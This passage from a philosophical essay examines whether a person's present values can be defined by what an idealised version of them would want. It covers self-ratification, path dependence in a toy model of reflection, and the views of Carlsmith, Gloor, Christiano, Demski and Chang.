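A theorist could add rules for resolving such conflicts, but the rules would contain value judgements. Giovanni will probably lose his suit if he has to prefer the simplest principles, but he may be able to keep it if he has to stay close to his intuitions. The fact that simple theories have often turned out to be true in physics is a poor reason to prefer simple principles here, because on the constitutive reading there is no independent truth about value for them to match. This problem is close to Enoch's challenge, and it also applies to consulting Giovanni when he is calm, giving him more empathy or removing his "biases". These may be good ideas, but the facts alone can't justify preferring them.

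We could instead use whichever procedure the agent endorses. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, but people can be as torn about procedures as about anything else. Telling Giovanni to use his preferred procedure might then be like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them by the best rule. Carlsmith imagines that the kind of moral parliament Bob would set up depends on the weather, his breakfast or which books he read first. If we asked Bob which of these parliaments best represented his plans, his answer might also depend on the weather.

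Even someone who has a definite procedure for reflection can be wrong about it. Some people would fix their beliefs and values early and never learn anything that might disturb them. If their actual attitudes determine the right procedure, they can't be making a mistake, however little they know. They also can't reject the procedure because it gives a bad result, though a father might reasonably reject a principle of impartiality because it would stop him favouring his daughter.

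Saying that these people would choose a better procedure if they thought about it more carefully appeals to their idealised attitudes. This leads to the same circle as asking an idealised Fred how to idealise him.

### Why approval afterwards proves little

A theorist could break the circle by looking for an idealisation that its own product would choose. Let *C*(*x*) be the idealisation that *x* would choose for the actual agent *a*. Then *I* is *self-ratifying* if

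*C*(*I*(*a*)) = *I*.

Yudkowsky's series of idealisations, in which each improved self chooses the next, would end at a process that chooses itself. But many terrible processes also meet this condition.

Suppose a kidnapper brainwashes a woman into wanting nothing but paperclips, and let *B* be the brainwashing. If we ask her afterwards what process she should have gone through, she will choose *B*, because it produces someone who cares about the only thing she now thinks matters. So *C*(*B*(*a*)) = *B*. If a different kidnapper had made her want only postage stamps, she would have approved of that too. As with the pill that makes murder seem right, her approval comes from the values whose authority is in doubt.

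Good procedures can also fail the test. Suppose the woman spends a year reading widely and talking to wise friends. By the end she thinks more clearly and realises that a year wasn't enough. She would have chosen two years, so her year of reflection is not self-ratifying. A procedure that makes people humble is therefore less likely to pass than one that makes them dogmatic.

We could also require her approval beforehand. This rules out the brainwashing, since she would never agree to it. But it brings back the problem with the Muggletonians, since she could also reject any change she disliked.

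### Checks on the checks

Another safeguard is to have other versions of the person examine each step. Carlsmith considers the proposal that what is valuable for someone is what ten copies of them would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies may take a step in their reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years.

The second group could also make mistakes. We could have a hundred copies spend a million years checking its work, but then we would want someone to check the hundred. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number, and pictures an army of copies that can never move because it is always waiting for another supervisor.

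In ordinary life we stop reflecting when another check isn't worth the time, much like under London and Mohseni's rule for refining one's options. But a definition doesn't have to save time, so its stopping point needs some other justification. On the tracking reading, we can stop once more checking wouldn't make the procedure more accurate. On the constitutive reading, friendship might be valuable for someone if the procedure has her copies think for a thousand years but not if it has them think for two thousand, which is very hard to believe. The choice between the two lengths would be harmless only if both led to the same answer.

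### A small model of path dependence

Suppose Ines has some money to give away. Her brother needs it, but several strangers need it more. Let *w* be the weight she gives to loyalty, so that 1 − *w* is the weight she gives to impartiality, and suppose that each round of reflection replaces *w* by

3*w*² − 2*w*³.

We can think of a round as Ines considering three separate cases and siding with loyalty in each with probability *w*. Her new weight is the probability that she sides with loyalty in at least two of them. She does so in all three with probability *w*³ and in exactly two with probability 3*w*²(1 − *w*), and these add up to the formula. She fits her principles to the majority of her verdicts, so whichever side she already favours gains weight.

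A weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 stays the same from round to round. The end points are stable. If Ines's weight drops from 1 to 0.95, the next round raises it to about 0.993. But 0.5 is unstable, because a small deviation from it grows by about half in each round.

| Rounds of reflection | Weight on loyalty, starting at 0.51 | Weight on loyalty, starting at 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
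| 8 | 0.739 | 0.261 |
| 10 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A difference Ines could hardly notice at the start therefore leads her to pure loyalty in one case and pure impartiality in the other. In both cases, she also approves of the result. The loyal Ines thinks reflection has cured her of a muddled concern for strangers, and the impartial Ines thinks it has cured her of favouritism.

The order of her experiences can have the same effect. Suppose Ines starts at 0.5. Her brother nurses her through an illness, which adds 0.05 to *w*, and she visits a refugee camp, which subtracts 0.05. She reflects for one round after each. If the illness comes first, it raises *w* to 0.55, and reflection raises it to about 0.575. The visit then lowers it to 0.525, and reflection raises it to about 0.537. Further reflection takes her to pure loyalty. If the visit comes first, she is at about 0.463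 after both rounds, and further reflection takes her to pure impartiality.

This model is an illustration, not a finding about how people reflect. Other formulas would give the opposite result. If each round moved *w* halfway towards 0.6, for example, Ines would approach 0.6 from any starting point, and the order of her experiences would make no lasting difference. Nobody knows which kind of formula describes people better.

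There are some reasons to expect the outcome of real reflection to depend on how it is done. Gloor's *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* imagines a comfortable retreat where someone can think for as long as she likes, with a superintelligent adviser and experiments in virtual reality. She could test how her views would have developed if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. But she would have to decide how to use all this. Years alone could make her lonely, while any companions she chose would influence her. With the outside world on pause, nobody would urgently need her help, so she might never develop the commitment that emergencies can produce. The adviser would also have to choose how to word its advice, and the wording might sway her.

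If such details affect the outcome, a person's values may be what Gloor calls *under-defined*, meaning that even someone who knew everything about her beliefs and psychology couldn't identify one set of values as hers.

### A self the size of a galaxy

Even if reflection led to a single end point, that end point could be too remote from the agent to have any authority. Carlsmith thinks a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-read human, and imagines "galaxy Joe", an enhanced version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

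Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing in intricate patterns off tiny, mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal to the present Joe, though he says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no. Joe can create either this world or one where happy puppies play in the grass. He finds the puppies appealing, but galaxy Joe warns that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

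On the tracking reading, Joe should ask how reliable galaxy Joe is. Galaxy Joe's intelligence and knowledge are evidence that he is reliable, but the process that produced him may have gone wrong. On the constitutive reading, there must be some other reason to give galaxy Joe's wants authority over Joe. It isn't enough that Joe would share those wants if he became galaxy Joe. Someone could in principle enlarge a dog's mind to the size of a galaxy, but few of us would think the resulting mind should decide whether to put the dog down.

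A small child often does well to trust a parent whose reasons she can't follow. So, as a rule about whose advice to take, it seems too strict to say that an ideal self loses its authority when the present self can no longer follow its reasons. Yudkowsky sets a similar limit on how far people should extrapolate a friend's wishes.

In another of Carlsmith's thought experiments, trust fades gradually. A ghostly version of Carlsmith can travel anywhere in space and time but is not much cleverer than the original. If this ghost said "don't", Carlsmith would be inclined to listen. But if the ghost copies itself, builds a civilisation and alters its own mind until nobody alive today could understand it, Carlsmith becomes less confident in its values. Whether the ghosts have gone wrong then starts to look like something to decide rather than discover.

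If we are asking what Joe values *now*, the limit seems to come much earlier. Joe might have good reason to trust galaxy Joe and build the mirrors. But it would be strange to say he values the mirrors today unless they would serve something he already cares about.

### Looking for agreement

Almost any reasonable way of reflecting might lead to the same answer. More checks would then change nothing, and we wouldn't need to choose between procedures. Some people think it makes sense to act as if this is true. They argue that someone who sticks to her present opinions may miss the answer if the procedures converge, and that she loses nothing by reflecting if they don't, since no end point is then better than another.

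Gloor replies that people with firm convictions have something to lose. If Ines is already devoted to her brother, reflection might lead her to give up that devotion, even though a slightly different process would have strengthened it. Relying on reflection looks like a much better bet for someone who has no idea what to value.

Convergence might not be enough. Carlsmith raises the possibility that every version of a person on the way to full information would come to accept some idea that is still wrong in some sense. A defender of the tracking reading can say that they all made the same mistake. A constitutive theorist has to accept the result or find a further standard by which to reject it. Even a good end point could be far from where the person started. If all of Joe's possible paths led to the mirrors, his ideal wants would be definite, but his present love of puppies would be a terrible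 approximation to them. Convergence would therefore give *V*(*a*) ≈ *W*(*I*(*a*)) a definite right-hand side without showing that the two sides are close.

If the routes don't converge, a theorist can rely on whatever most of the end points have in common. Carlsmith doubts that many of a person's possible ideal selves would try to eat as many bricks as they could, so devoting one's life to that would be a mistake by nearly all their standards. Likewise, both of Ines's ideal selves would presumably rather give the money to someone who needs it than burn it. Some vagueness about the rest may be tolerable, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have.

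But "most" assumes that we can count ideal selves, and it isn't clear how. If a thousand slightly different routes lead to impartiality and only one leads to loyalty, most ideal selves are impartial, but describing the routes in less detail might give a different count. Requiring all the selves to agree would avoid counting, but it would exclude Ines's special concern for her brother from her ideal wants, because her impartial self doesn't share it. Yet she gives loyalty about half the weight in her decisions today, so it is one of her present values. She may learn what to avoid from what her ideal selves agree on, but that agreement can leave out some of what matters most to her.

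### Small steps and guarded convictions

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, replied to Carlsmith that the judgement of an idealised self is a useful guide to what is good, but not a definition of it. Someone could begin with modest improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction or ending conflicts that leave no time to think. The slightly improved self could then choose the next step. Having each self approve the next change before it happens works better than testing for approval afterwards, and it would exclude the kidnapper's brainwashing.

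Christiano expects the method to quickly become less useful. Once it has fixed the most obvious problems, hard questions remain about which further changes are best. Even the early steps involve value judgements, since different improvements could strengthen different sides of a person with conflicting desires.

In the model, when Ines starts at 0.51, no round changes *w* by as much as 0.1. If she accepts any change smaller than that, she will accept every step on the way to pure loyalty, even though she might have refused the whole change if offered it at the start. We could let the original Ines veto any later step, but she would be judging selves she may not understand. Small steps can give her a good reason to trust the next version of herself, but they don't show that the last version reveals what the first one values.

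Gloor would let Ines protect some of her opinions from the start. Gloor calls this a *conservative* strategy for reflection and calls the protected opinions *convictions*. Someone with an *open-minded* strategy tries to learn as much as possible before forming any convictions. Gloor thinks neither strategy is best for everyone and that nearly everyone should avoid the extremes.

The main argument is that nobody can reflect without relying on her own judgement somewhere. Even an open-minded person in the retreat has to decide whom to invite and which experiments to trust. If Ines can rely on her judgement about such strange matters, it is hard to see why she can't rely on it about her brother, whom she has known all her life. She also doesn't have to think that everyone who disagrees has made a mistake. Gloor compares her to an athlete who trains for marathons while knowing that other people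 think of fitness as the ability to sprint.

Suppose Ines is convinced that loyalty should never have a weight below 0.4. If the weight starts at 0.49, she would stop after five rounds, when it is about 0.425, because a sixth would lower it to about 0.388. She would become somewhat more impartial but would not abandon her brother.

A guarded conviction may be a prejudice. A slave owner could have guarded his belief in slavery in the same way, and Gloor acknowledges that many intelligent and otherwise decent people have failed to notice moral catastrophes around them. This risk is a good reason for most of us to keep reflecting, but it matters less to an account of present values, because the slave owner, like Stalin, probably did value what he wanted. If we accept guarded convictions, though, ideal wants can define only the values that those convictions don't settle.

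### Correction at every level

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, accepts the regress of checks and tries to make use of it. Demski asks how a machine could learn what people want from it when any instruction might be mistaken. People can comment on how the machine interprets their instructions, but these comments may be mistaken too, and so may comments on how it learns from comments. Demski proposes letting the machine learn at every level and treat none as final. Nobody can give separate feedback on infinitely many levels, so the machine would have to apply what it learns at one level to the others.

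Demski's main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly even though the people around them make mistakes. No rulebook, collection of texts or set of people's judgements is the final authority on correct usage. We can notice faults in a rule of grammar and then in how we judge such rules.

Ines could learn from each correction to her values without assuming that it is the last. For example, she might decide that she has been too hard on her brother, and later notice that she is always hard on him when she is tired. Later still, she might realise that she blames tiredness for any opinion she finds uncomfortable.

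This avoids having to choose an unquestionable starting point. One reader objected that people are bad at giving feedback at high levels because they overlook things that would be obvious in a particular case. Demski agrees that the method can't work unless people supply enough good information at each level. The method also doesn't guarantee what a definition of present values needs, because an endless series of sensible corrections need not settle on anything. Ines might swing between being too harsh and too lenient for as long as she reflected, with a good reason for every change. There would then be no final set of ideal wants for her present values to approximate.

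### Choices that make values

Carlsmith's own response is to question whether every decision has to match some further standard. Suppose you should do whatever you would do if you were fully informed, and you are already fully informed but still have to decide. Then you should do whatever you would do in your present situation, which is what you are trying to work out, so at some point you have to choose without a further standard to match.

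Carlsmith suggests that such choices partly create a person's values, and that people have to make them throughout reflection, not only at the end. People can also refuse to follow an ideal self. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed to think that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to accept that self's authority. What he would become under certain conditions is just another fact, and he has to decide how to respond to it.

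Carlsmith takes the contrast between passive and active choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021) distinguishes reasons that are given to us from reasons we create. Our desires can give us reasons, but we can't have a desire at will. If someone offered you a million dollars to want to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake, you probably couldn't make yourself want to. Chang thinks we can nonetheless create some reasons by willing something. She recognises that this may seem to let people justify murder just by willing it, and that created reasons may seem arbitrary.

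These worries are less pressing if people create reasons only when the reasons they already have don't settle what to do. Chang's examples of such *hard choices* include choosing between medicine and architecture, or between the country and the city. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang describes the options in a hard choice as *on a par*, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. If medicine and architecture were equally good for someone, a small pay rise for architects would make architecture better. But she might find that the extra money doesn't settle the matter. Chang thinks that knowing more need not make such a choice easier, and that it would be wrong to settle it just by tossing a coin.

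People can respond to a hard choice by committing to an option or drifting into it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's example of a woman choosing a partner from Tom, Dick and Harry. She makes Harry the best partner for her by committing to him, but if she drifts into a relationship with him, he remains on a par with the others, even though she still chooses him intentionally. Whether she commits or drifts affects which values she has from then on.

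A draft paper, Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, adds that only an actual commitment can have this effect. In Chang's example, a hiring committee uses a computer to rank candidates and finds that Arun and Bing are on a par. Arun is more productive, while Bing solves problems more creatively and works better in a team. If the committee commits to productivity, Arun becomes the better candidate, and productivity counts for more in later decisions. But if the computer merely predicts this commitment, it would be wrong to rank Arun first, even if its predictions are always accurate. Chang also thinks later rankings can properly depend on which hard cases came up earlier, because people's values develop as they make commitments.

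If Chang is right, this is a serious problem for defining present values by ideal wants. Knowing that Ines would commit to loyalty after ideal reflection would not make loyalty more important to her today, just as a promise she would have made in other circumstances doesn't bind her now. She could become either her loyal self or her impartial self, and neither would have to be the correct account of who she already is. Path dependence would then be a normal part of life, not a fault in her reflection. Choosing between the two selves on her behalf could misrepresent her. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, describes forcing a ranking on options that are on a par as a distortion of value.

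One could reply that Ines's options aren't on a par and that she doesn't know which is better. This reply is easiest to defend on the tracking reading, where one option could be better even if nobody ever discovered it. On the constitutive reading, something in Ines's psychology would have to make one option better, and her psychology may support both options equally.

But subjectivists can't simply borrow Chang's view, because she doesn't think that values depend only on what people want after idealisation. She argues that a narcissist could have true beliefs about the facts and perfectly coherent preferences and still be a narcissist. On her view, independent values can limit what a commitment achieves. Carlsmith's version has no such limits, and Carlsmith therefore needs another explanation of why Ines couldn't make a life of eating bricks valuable just by choosing it. Carlsmith admits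 to lacking a complete account, but notes that people aren't indifferent between the options in the choices in question, as they would be between two identical bales of hay. Ines cares about her brother and about the strangers, so she has something to commit to on either side. She doesn't care about eating bricks, and we can know that without asking what she would want after ideal reflection.
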